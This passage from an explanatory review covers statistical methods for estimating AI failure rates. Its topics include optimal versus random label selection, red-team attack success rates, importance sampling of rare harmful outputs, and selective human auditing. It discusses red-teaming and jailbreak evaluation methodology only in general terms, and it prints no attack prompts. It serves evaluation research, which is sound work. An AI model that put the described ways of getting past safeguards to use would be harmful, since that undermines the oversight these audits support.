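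In the simulations, each item had 15 features, and the response was a linear function plus a sine term, τ sin(Σxⱼ²), and noise. The pools held 100,000 or 1,000,000 items. The researchers also ran tests on two real datasets, one of 4,188,261 chemical sensor readings and one of 515,345 songs. The task for the songs was to predict the release year from 90 acoustic features.

The table gives results for 1,000 labels. Each entry is the percentage by which the squared prediction error exceeds that of a line fitted to every label in the pool. The simulated results are for 100,000 items and τ = 3.

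| Data | Simple random sample | IBOSS (D-type) | LowCon | ELOS (V-type) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, features with many extreme values | 1.56% | 0.25% | 1.04% | 0.24% |
| Simulated, normally distributed features | 1.54% | 1.07% | 1.44% | 0.77% |
| Chemical sensors | 1.58% | 5.21% | 2.24% | 0.73% |
| Song release years | 11.97% | 1.21% | 13.56% | 0.83% |

ELOS had the smallest error in all four rows. On the songs, LowCon did slightly worse than the random sample. On the chemical sensors, LowCon halved the random sample's error, while IBOSS more than tripled it. LowCon, IBOSS and random sampling ranked in the same order in tests on 10,000 held-out items from each real dataset.

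However, none of these tests shows much about bias from a wrong model. In the simulations, the sum inside the sine averages about 150 with normal features, and the sine repeats every time the sum rises by 6.3. Items with broadly similar features can therefore fall anywhere on the wave, so the misfit behaves almost like noise. This probably explains why changing τ from 0 to 5 hardly affected the ranking of the methods.

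For the real datasets, Kong and colleagues fitted a line to all the data, shuffled the gaps between the labels and the line, and added them back to the line to make new labels. This *residual bootstrap* preserves the size of the gaps but removes any link between them and the features. The average new label then lies exactly on the line, so the methods differ only in variance. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate structured misfit, but argue that assuming one particular form of misfit would be just as restrictive.

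### When the misfit has a pattern

Li and Meng (2021), in *Modern Subsampling Methods for Large-Scale Least Squares Regression*, predicted diamond prices from weight and two measures of shape. They resampled whole diamonds from a dataset of nearly 54,000, which kept each price with its features and so preserved the pattern in the data. They then measured the squared distance between the coefficients from a small selection and those from the full dataset.

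With 15 labels, the average squared distance was 6.02 for simple random samples and 9.70 for IBOSS. With 60 labels, it fell to 1.52 for random samples but only to 8.31 for IBOSS. For two other D-optimal methods, it stayed near 11 throughout. We would expect bias to produce an error that barely shrinks as labels are added. Li and Meng attribute IBOSS's poor result to the less linear pattern in the diamond data, where the line explained 85.4% of the variation in price. On the chemical sensor data, where the line explained 99.9% of the variation, IBOSS performed about as well as random sampling.

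Random sampling that favoured informative items did better, as it did in Azriel's simulations. With 60 labels, sampling in proportion to h(x) and using inverse-probability weights reduced the squared distance for the diamonds to 0.94.

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with 10,000 items and 10 or 20 features. The departures from a linear model included a wave in one feature, the square of a feature and the product of two features. IBOSS did well when the linear model was correct, but its results were inconsistent when the model was wrong and occasionally worse than uniform sampling.

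In their own tests of structured misfit, Kong and colleagues compared ELOS with a *coreset* method, which an auditor couldn't use because it needs all the labels before choosing items. The results below are for 100,000 items, in the same percentages as before.

| Departure from the line | ELOS, 100 labels | ELOS, 1,000 labels | Coreset, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 1.16% | 0.25% | 0.99% |
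| Smooth rise with distance from the centre | 1.96% | 0.32% | 0.78% |
| Interaction between two features | 1.86% | 0.26% | 1.18% |
| Jump when one feature exceeds 1 | 38.50% | 27.11% | 8.50% |

ELOS handled the smooth departures well, including two that were not waves. But it failed on the jump, where using ten times as many labels removed less than a third of the error. The comparison doesn't include a random sample, which would approach the pool's best line and probably have around 2% extra error with 1,000 labels.

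The jump is also the departure most like the example pool, where failures are rare up to a risk score of 1 and common at 2. Safety failures could plausibly jump like this, for instance if a system refuses harmful requests until an attack is sophisticated enough.

Kong and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't guarantee good results for every fixed departure from the assumed model, and suggest that minimax criteria might protect better against unfavourable departures. They also propose using a small pilot to find a better model before choosing the remaining items. Their theory covers only linear regression with equal noise for every item, which yes/no labels don't have.

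### Which assumption an auditor can check

The √d bound requires a limit on the misfit for every kind of item. The auditor can't confirm this limit without labelling almost everything, because one unlabelled kind may have an unusual failure rate. The lower bound relies on this possibility.

The random-direction assumption is easier to test because it implies that departures cancel out within any large group chosen by its features. If the example pool's misfit had a random direction, the average departure among the 3,000 medium-risk responses would typically be about 0.06 points. The actual average is −4.5 points. Even a modest random sample from that group could reveal the problem, but the auditor has to know which groups to examine, and with 20 features a jump could occur in many places.

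An auditor who wants only the failure rate can test the line without choosing any groups, by labeling a random sample from the whole pool and averaging the gaps between the labels and the line's predictions. With 300 random labels, the average gap for the D-optimal line has a standard error of 0.99 points, even if we ignore the uncertainty in the line itself. The same labels estimate the failure rate directly with a standard error of 1.02 points, so confirming that the line gives the right rate takes about as many labels as measuring the rate without it.

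## Measuring a rate, predicting items or finding failures

People who favour optimal design, random sampling or robust design also disagree because they often want different things from the labels. An auditor may want a failure rate, predictions for unlabelled items, a ranking of two systems or a list of failures to fix.

Suppose an update to the example system halves its failure rate at every risk score. If the auditor runs both versions on 300 prompts drawn at random from the example pool, the expected difference is 1.6 percentage points with a standard error of 1.25, so the audit will often miss it. On 300 high-risk prompts, the old version fails about 20% of the time and the new one about 10%, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors. Testing on high-risk prompts is far more reliable for ranking the versions, but the old version's 20% failure rate on them is more than six times its rate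 on the whole pool.

Even the ranking may not hold for the whole pool. If the update halved the failure rate at score 2 but raised it from 1% to 3% at score 0, the pool would have 340 failures instead of 320, even though the update would still do better on the high-risk prompts.

Prediction can also need fewer labels than estimation. Suppose 20 high-risk responses include four failures. That is strong evidence that a high-risk response is more likely to pass than fail, which is all a classifier needs. But the 95% interval for the group's failure rate runs from 6% to 44%, which alone leaves the pool's rate uncertain by almost 4 points. *Active learning* uses earlier labels to choose each item, and it can improve classifiers very quickly. Morimoto and colleagues point out that these results do not help to estimate an average unless the features predict the labels perfectly.

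An LLM judge's predictions can replace some human labels but not all of them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels are still needed. If predictions based on the judge have a correlation of ρ with the human labels, matching the precision of n\* human labels takes at least n\*(1 − ρ²) human labels, however many items the judge reads. With ρ² = 0.7, an auditor who wants the precision of 200 human labels needs at least 60, and needs 65 if the judge reads 2,000 items.

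### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

Developers face the same choice between hard and typical prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives results for a test set built around cases that earlier models handled badly. It says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes another approach, in which OpenAI replays past user conversations with a new model and counts how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the tests covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing any data on its actual use. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions from replayed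 conversations got the direction right 92% of the time. Predictions from challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

Replaying conversations requires a log of them, which outside auditors usually can't get because the conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) consider public chat data as a substitute.

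### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

Let pⱼ be the chance that a system answers question j correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pⱼ over the benchmark's n questions. Generalized accuracy is its average over a wider population, with the n questions treated as a random sample from it. If the system attempts each question K times, the variances of the estimates are

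benchmark accuracy: W/(nK)

generalized accuracy: (B + W/K)/n

where W is the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), the variation between attempts at the same question, and B is the variance of pⱼ between questions.

For example, suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a system always answers 120 of them correctly and has a 50% chance of answering each of the other 80 correctly. Its accuracy is 80%, W is 0.10 and B is 0.06.

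| Attempts per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 1.9 points |

More attempts can reduce the first error almost to zero, but the second never falls below 1.7 points. If a person has to judge every attempt, new questions are a better use of the budget for generalized accuracy. Repeated attempts make sense when scoring is automatic and good questions are scarce.

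Evaluators often compute a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. NIST finds that the resulting confidence interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy, but repeated attempts can narrow it. NIST calls its own version of this calculation *regression-free* because it only averages scores.

The alternative is a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, it assumes that

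log(pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ)) = μ + uⱼ

where μ is the system's overall ability on the benchmark and uⱼ is how easy question j is, drawn from a bell curve. Keller and colleagues compared the two methods on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When the mixed model was well specified, it gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals.

That condition matters because the extra precision comes from the model's assumptions. If a benchmark mixes easy questions with a cluster that the system almost never answers correctly, a single bell curve fits that mix badly, and the narrower interval may understate the uncertainty. NIST notes that there are some ways to check a mixed model's assumptions. The risk is also smaller than with the D-optimal line in the example pool, because the system attempts every question and none are left out on the basis of the model.

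The model can also show where more data would help. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one on word problems about simple tables and one on logical fallacies. Compared with the logical fallacies, results on the table problems varied more between questions and less between attempts at the same question. New questions would therefore add more precision for the table problems than repeated attempts would.

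### When labels are very scarce

The case for an explicit model is stronger when each test has only a few results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Conventional methods such as t-tests need roughly 20 to 30 results per group, which may be unaffordable because some tasks for AI agents cost hundreds of dollars per attempt.

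HiBayES uses *hierarchical* models, which treat related groups as similar but not identical. The estimate for each group then combines its own results with those of the others, which is called *partial pooling*. Suppose an auditor labels ten responses on each of ten topics and finds four failures, two of them on the same topic. That topic's own failure rate is 20%, but the overall rate is 4%. If the model gives the overall rate as much weight as 40 extra labels, the topic's estimate becomes

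(2 + 0.04 × 40)/(10 + 40) = 7.2%

A topic with no failures gets an estimate of 3.2% instead of zero, which is more sensible after only ten labels.

Partial pooling can hide a real problem. If the unusual topic really fails 20% of the time, an estimate of 7.2% is badly misleading. The model uses the differences between topics to estimate how much weight to give the overall rate, but four failures provide little information about those differences, so the result depends heavily on the prior. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires more checks than a t-test.

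Partial pooling also can't correct for how someone chose the items. If a tester picked ten prompts per topic because they looked likely to cause failures, the estimated failure rate is too high overall as well as within each topic.

### What an attack success rate measures

Red-teamers pick attacks because they might work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports 38,961 attacks, and on average testers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Some testers were much better than others, so a more skilled team could have raised the success rate without any change to the systems. The 35% also doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see a failure.

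*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate means little until researchers state what it estimates. To do so, researchers need to define success, describe the population of attack goals, and specify the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed.

More attempts can greatly raise an attack's reported success rate. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method got 392 responses per prompt and kept the most promising, while the second got one. In their test, sending each harmful prompt unmodified 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, produced at least one success for 83% of prompts.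 The best specialised attack in another study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

The prompts themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a study had used to test for violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one prompt, been borderline for seven, and been clearly acceptable for two.

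Errors by the judge add another distortion. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

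*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in practice. Of 76 red-teaming papers, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The study also applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models, and the attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable than the other model (4.4% against 1.9%), while another rated it as less vulnerable (3.5% against 7.7%). A human annotator found little difference between the two (4.2% and 5.0%).

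All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered successful attacks, so the evaluators disagreed about most of the cases that determine the rate. Some disagreements came from different definitions of harm, but others were errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point but not definitive.

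Red-teaming is still just as useful for finding failures. Chouldechova and colleagues accept it as a kind of existence proof, since one genuine success shows that a failure is possible.

An unsuccessful attack campaign is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last response, has run only one. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or random seed and no information shared between the two.

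Let q₁ be the chance that such a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of nine. If q₀ is 0.85, they fall by a factor of only 1.5, even though the campaign is just as good at breaking unsafe systems. Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running the campaign against a system known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report it.

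### Sampling from a stated population

The most direct way to turn attack results into a failure rate is to define a population of attacks and sample from it at random. For example, an auditor could randomly draw 300 attacks from a log of every attack users attempted last month. The share that succeeded would estimate the failure rate among all the logged attacks. The auditor could multiply that rate by the share of traffic that consists of attacks to estimate how much attacks add to the failure rate in all traffic.

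Public benchmarks don't provide such a population. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the benchmark prompts were designed as attacks. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

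Even a perfect benchmark score puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless something links the benchmark's prompts to the prompts users send. All the failures could be on prompts that users send often but the benchmark almost never includes.

### Using known selection probabilities

An auditor can favour likely failures and still estimate their rate, provided the selection probabilities are known. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this idea to the many responses a model could give to a single prompt. They sample from a modified model that produces harmful responses more often, then weight each response by

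(probability under the original model)/(probability under the modified model)

This is *importance sampling*, which uses the same principle as Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Suppose the probability of a particular harmful response is 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the modified one. A sample of 500 from the modified model contains about 50 such responses. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 from the original model has a 95% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

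The modified model must be able to produce every response that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the modified model rarely produces some kinds of failure, their weights become very large and the estimate can collapse. Suppose a second kind of failure has a probability of 1 in 20,000 under the original model but only 1 in a million under the modified one. A sample of 500 would almost always miss it, and the estimate would be too low. If the sample did include one such failure, its weight of 50 would add 10 percentage points to the estimate.

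In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using a second one. They periodically shift effort towards partly written responses that look more likely to end in failure.

These methods estimate the chance of failure on a given prompt, so estimating the failure rate in use still requires a representative sample of prompts. They also don't work with attacks written by human red-teamers, because nobody knows the probability that a person would have thought of a particular attack. A program that generates attacks from a list of options can record the probability of each one.

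### Using the overlap between testers

If two testers search the same pool independently, the overlap between their findings can show how many failures they both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. If one tester finds n₁ failures, the other finds n₂, and m are in both lists, the estimated total is

n₁n₂/m

For example, if the testers find 40 and 50 failures with 20 in common, the estimated total is 100. The second tester found half of the first tester's failures, so the 50 they found are probably half of all the failures. Dividing the estimated total by the size of the pool gives a failure rate.

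The testers don't need to be equally skilled, but one tester finding a failure must not make the other more or less likely to find it. This condition usually doesn't hold when some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose both testers search only the high-risk responses in the example pool, and each independently finds 80 of the 200 failures there. They will have about 32 in common, so the estimate is 200. This leaves out the other 120 failures in the pool, and the estimated failure rate is 2.0% instead of 3.2%.

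Testers who search in different places cause the opposite error, because the small overlap between their findings makes the estimate too high. *STAR* (2024) reports that two large red-teaming efforts with open-ended instructions concentrated on different areas. More specific shared instructions make such efforts easier to compare, but they could also lead both testers to the same failures and make the estimate too low.

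A further problem with open-ended red-teaming is that it has no fixed pool of items. Testers can keep writing variations of an attack, so someone must decide which ones count as the same failure. Even a correct count of distinct failures doesn't show how often users would encounter them.

### Tax audits that also estimate a rate

Tax authorities have long needed both to find violations and to estimate how common they are. To recover unpaid tax, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits returns that look suspicious. It separately audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate the total shortfall.

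In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could do both. They used returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had audited at random, so they knew the outcome for every return. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and received the results a year later. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data.

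Their method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling*, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions.
3. It picks a group at random, favouring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random from that group.
4. After the audits, it weights each result by the inverse of the return's selection probability.

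One setting controls how strongly the method favours high predictions, and another gives every group a minimum chance of selection. The table compares two versions with simpler methods. Bias and standard deviation are percentages of the true average unpaid tax per return.

| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Standard deviation | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
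| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5 | 14.7 | 53.1% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4 | 31.0 | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more precision | $40.5 million | 0.6 | 24.5 | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4 | 8.8 | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1 | 7.5 | 38.3% |

The more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much unpaid tax as random audits. The standard deviation of its estimate was 1.7 times as high, so its 600 audits estimated the average about as well as 216 random ones would have. The small biases for this method and for random audits are consistent with chance, but the bias from auditing only the highest predictions is much too large to be due to chance.

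The last two methods in the table used the model to estimate the average. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 10% for the mixed method, against 15% for random audits and 25% for the more precise version of Adaptive Bin Sampling. The mixed method was therefore the most accurate, even though it is biased. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public purposes because nothing guarantees that the bias will be small. In a real audit, auditors couldn't calculate the bias because they wouldn't know the outcomes for the returns they didn't audit.

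The same trade-off appears in the example pool. In the next table, the auditor draws items at random within each risk score and weights the groups by size.

| Labels at scores 0, 1, 2 | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the pool's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 180, 90, 30 (proportional) | 10 | 0.96 points |
| 126, 89, 85 (Neyman allocation) | 20 | 0.82 points |
| 47, 66, 187 (spread alone) | 39 | 1.05 points |
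| 20, 20, 260 | 53 | 1.65 points |
| 0, 0, 300 | 60 | No valid estimate |

Neyman allocation finds twice as many failures as proportional sampling and gives a better estimate. Allocating labels by spread alone finds four times as many failures, with a standard error only slightly higher. Shifting even more labels away from the lower-risk groups raises the standard error considerably. With only 20 labels in each of those groups, the sample may well miss every failure there, as a small pilot can.

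### Limiting how many failures escape review

An auditor may care more about catching most failures before they cause harm than about measuring the failure rate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit the share of an AI system's errors that no person reviews. Each decision comes with a confidence score. A person reviews every decision that scores below a threshold, and reviews each of the others with a small *spot-check* probability γ.

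After each review that finds an error, the threshold changes by

η(1 − π − α)/π

where η is a step size, α is the share of errors that may escape, and π is the probability with which the rule selected that decision for review. Suppose α is 10% and γ is 5%. An error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 17η, so people review more decisions. An error found below the threshold lowers it by only 0.1η. Spot checks count for so much because each error they find stands for 20 errors above the threshold. The increases and decreases balance when 10% of all errors escape.

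Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share escaping differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/(expected number of errors)

This holds even if the confidence scores are useless, although people then have to review more decisions. The researchers tested this rule and two more efficient versions on 7,040 responses from SORRY-Bench, about 30% of which were unsafe. An LLM judge supplied the confidence scores. All three methods kept the share of unsafe responses that escaped close to the target. On StrongREJECT, which includes attacks designed to fool automatic judges, the two more efficient versions slightly exceeded the target.

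The guarantee is weaker when failures are rare. With η and γ both at 0.05, the limit on the difference is about 2 percentage points for SORRY-Bench but 12.5 points for the example pool's 320 failures. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions, which works better when errors are rare. They assume that human reviewers are always right.

Catching most failures can require far more labels than estimating their rate. To catch 90% of the failures in the example pool, reviewers would have to find 288. Reviewing all 4,000 medium- and high-risk responses would uncover only 260. Finding the other 28 would take about 2,800 low-risk reviews, for a total of 6,800. An auditor with 300 labels can estimate the failure rate to within a couple of percentage points but cannot come close to catching most of the failures.

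With a larger budget, spot checks can help both to find failures and to measure their rate, because each response's chance of being checked is known. Suppose people review all 1,000 high-risk responses and a random 5% of the others, which takes 1,450 labels. They would find about 206 failures, compared with 46 in a simple random sample of the same size. The standard error of the pool's failure rate would be about 0.48 points, only slightly more than the random sample's 0.43, but 114 failures would still go unreviewed.

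## What trials on language models have found

Researchers have tested several of these methods on language models, mostly by replay. They take a dataset that already has a verdict on every item, hide the verdicts, and reveal only those for the items each method selects within its budget. They then compare each method's estimate with the result from the full set of verdicts. In most of these trials, an item is a benchmark question and a computer checks the answer, so the main cost is running the system rather than paying people to check answers.

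How well a method appears to perform depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) replayed human judgements of 19 question-answering systems, with 1,000 answers per system. They adapted a published method that favours answers on which an automatic score is likely to be wrong. With about 250 labels per system and the same estimator, the adapted method had a lower mean squared error than uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems. But uniform sampling does not use the automatic scores to choose answers. When the comparison was a simpler plan that grouped answers by score and drew at random within each group, the adapted method did better for only four systems.

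An apparent gain from selecting items can also come from the estimator. Many selection methods use past results to predict the answers to items they skipped. Those predictions can also be used with a random sample, and a trial that doesn't do so can't show how much of the gain comes from selection.

### Predicting scores from a few questions

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) compared optimal selection of questions with random selection, and gave random selection an equally good estimator. The dataset holds the answers of 65 language models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers fitted an item response model with three abilities, one of which affected every question, to the answers of 55 language models. They then chose a few questions for each of the other ten and used the answers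 to predict accuracy on tasks those ten had not attempted. Optimal selection here meant V-optimality, which picks each new question to reduce the expected variance of the predictions as much as possible.

After 16 questions, the predictions for 112 held-out tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. Reaching that accuracy took 141,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) with V-optimality, compared with almost 400,000 with random selection. Choosing questions by their expected benefit divided by their expected length, which favors short questions, reduced the total to 22,000. Choosing the shortest questions regardless of how informative they were worked much worse.

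An error of 7 points is acceptable for a rough profile of a new system but too large for deciding whether an update changed its accuracy by 2 points. The error fell slowly as questions were added, and still averaged between 5 and 6 points after 128. Some of this is noise in the targets, which could account for around 3 points because each held-out score came from only 128 questions. The rest may be misfit, which extra labels don't remove. With 1,024 questions, a separate ridge regression for each task predicted better than the item response model, though the comparison somewhat favours regression because regression learns each target task directly.

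The differences were smaller when the questions and the target came from the same benchmark. With 128 questions, the average error was 3.38 points for V-optimal selection, 3.41 for choosing the most informative questions under a one-ability model, and 4.11 for a simple average pulled towards the scores of other language models.

D-optimality did well in a trial on a working product. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an analytics agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Its developers test it on 519 questions, which takes about three hours each time. The researchers fitted their models to 287 test runs from the first 28 days and replayed 287 runs from the next 24 days. They wanted to estimate each run's pass rate on all the questions, as judged by an automated grader.

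They compared random samples with fixed sets that took one question from each level of difficulty, and with two adaptive methods. One adaptive method assumed a single ability and chose the most informative question at each step. The other allowed for several abilities and used the sequential D-optimal rule. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Questions run | Random sample | Fixed set, spread by difficulty | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities (D-optimal) |
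|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The D-optimal method had the smallest error at every budget. A random sample would need about 330 questions to be as accurate as the D-optimal method was with 200. However, the estimate from the random sample was just its raw pass rate, while the adaptive methods also used an item response model to predict results on the skipped questions. She and Lin did not test random selection with the same kind of predictions, so it is unclear how much D-optimal selection contributed.

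They chose the fixed sets for the product anyway. Developers can run a fixed set in parallel, know its cost in advance, and compare two versions question by question. An adaptive test has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question. The fixed sets also hardly depend on the model. With 200 questions, a weighted average of the answers had an error of 1.43 points, and adding the model's predictions lowered it only to 1.40.

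Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, wanted scores that rise smoothly as a language model trains and that predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a one-ability model to results from 102 language models. They then tested six other language models, using versions of each saved at between 61 and 94 stages of training. For each version, they repeatedly chose the question that was most informative at the version's current estimated ability.

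With ten questions per benchmark, the adaptive method's average error in predicted rank was 10.1 places, against 20.0 for an existing method. With 50 questions, the errors were 8.8 and 15.2 places. With 143 questions, the adaptive method's error was 8.6 places and a different existing method's was 8.7, but the adaptive method's scores fluctuated less than a third as much from one stage to the next. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better rank predictions to the item response model and the smaller fluctuations to the choice of questions.

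### When informative questions do worse than random ones

In the product trial, the adaptive method that assumed a single ability did worse than a random sample at 50 questions. Its error was 6.46 points, compared with 4.41 for the random sample. It chose the best questions for its model, but that model was too simple for the agent. Allowing several abilities more than halved the adaptive method's error. Comparing the two versions is close to a direct test of misspecification, although they also used different predictions for the skipped questions.

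More elaborate fixed sets could also have larger errors than random samples. She and Lin grouped questions with similar past results and took the most typical question from each group. With 200 questions, this had an error of 2.51 points, compared with 1.79 for a random sample. Grouping questions by their fitted item parameters gave an error of 2.47. Using predictions from the item response model reduced both errors, but neither fell below the random sample's.

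*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested two rules for choosing questions against random choice, with identical scoring. One rule chose the questions that were most informative at a single level of ability. The other averaged the information over the uncertainty in each question's difficulty. The test used the answers of 12 language models to 29,309 questions from 11 benchmarks. The goal was to recover the ranking that an item response model gave the 12 language models when it used all the questions.

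The next table gives Kendall's τ between the full ranking and the ranking Mandujano Reyes got by re-estimating the abilities from each set of questions. τ is 1 when the two orders are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated. The random column is an average over repeated draws.

| Questions | Most information, single estimate | Most information, averaged | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
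| 100 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Random questions did better in 19 of 20 comparisons across all the budgets and both scoring methods, the second of which is based on raw accuracy. In the remaining comparison, they did worse by 0.001.

Mandujano Reyes attributes this to the target, a full ranking that came from the same fitted model that scored each small set. Almost any reasonable set could therefore recover it. An outside reference, such as people's preferences between chatbots, might have favoured the informative questions. The shared model explains why random sets did so well, but not why the informative sets did so much worse.

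A likely reason for the poor results is that questions suited to one level of ability give little information about other levels, so a set chosen for one level can leave the rest of the ranking poorly determined. By the single-estimate rule, 88% of the questions gave almost no information at the ability of the strongest language model, and 70% gave almost none at that of the weakest. The difficulties were also uncertain, since each was estimated from at most 12 answers. Averaging over this uncertainty reduced the shares of nearly uninformative questions to 7% and 9% and improved most of the results. Like the remedy for locally optimal designs, it replaces a single guess with a prior.

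### Drawing questions with known probabilities

Past results can also guide a random draw. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this with a method called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). FAQ learns a few hidden traits of each question and each earlier language model from past results, and uses them to predict whether a new model will answer correctly. It then draws questions one at a time, at first favouring those that help to estimate the new model's traits and later those with uncertain outcomes. FAQ's estimate is model-assisted, which means it uses the observed answers to correct the average prediction.

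Wu and colleagues used results from about 4,400 language models on roughly 21,600 questions, in two collections. They sorted the language models by release date, learned from the older half, and estimated each newer one's accuracy on the whole collection. With budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the questions, FAQ was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. For example, FAQ with 1,500 questions from a collection of 12,000 was about as precise as uniform sampling with 7,500. FAQ was also as precise as the strongest competing method with 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions. The researchers picked that competing method separately for each budget after seeing the results.

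The fivefold gain may be partly due to comparison with a weak form of uniform sampling. In the paper's formula, each question has the same independent chance of selection, and the estimate divides the number of correct answers by the expected number of questions, n. If the true accuracy is p, the variance of this estimate is roughly p/n, while an ordinary random sample of exactly n questions gives a variance of at most p(1 − p)/n. If the reported gains use the first formula, a fivefold gain for a language model with 40% accuracy would be about threefold against an ordinary sample.

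Uniform sampling also did not use FAQ's predictions. To measure the benefit of FAQ's selection rule, Wu and colleagues gave the same predictions to an older method that goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides at random whether to ask each one. FAQ had narrower intervals when the budget was below about 10% of the questions. At larger budgets the older method did better, and the best version of it asked every question with nearly the same probability, so its sampling was less targeted than FAQ's.

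In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated a language model's error rate on each of four benchmarks, which had between 198 and 12,032 questions. They needed no past results. They had a smaller model answer every question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers varied. They then approximated Neyman allocation, using how consistent the smaller model's answers were to estimate the spread of the larger model's errors.

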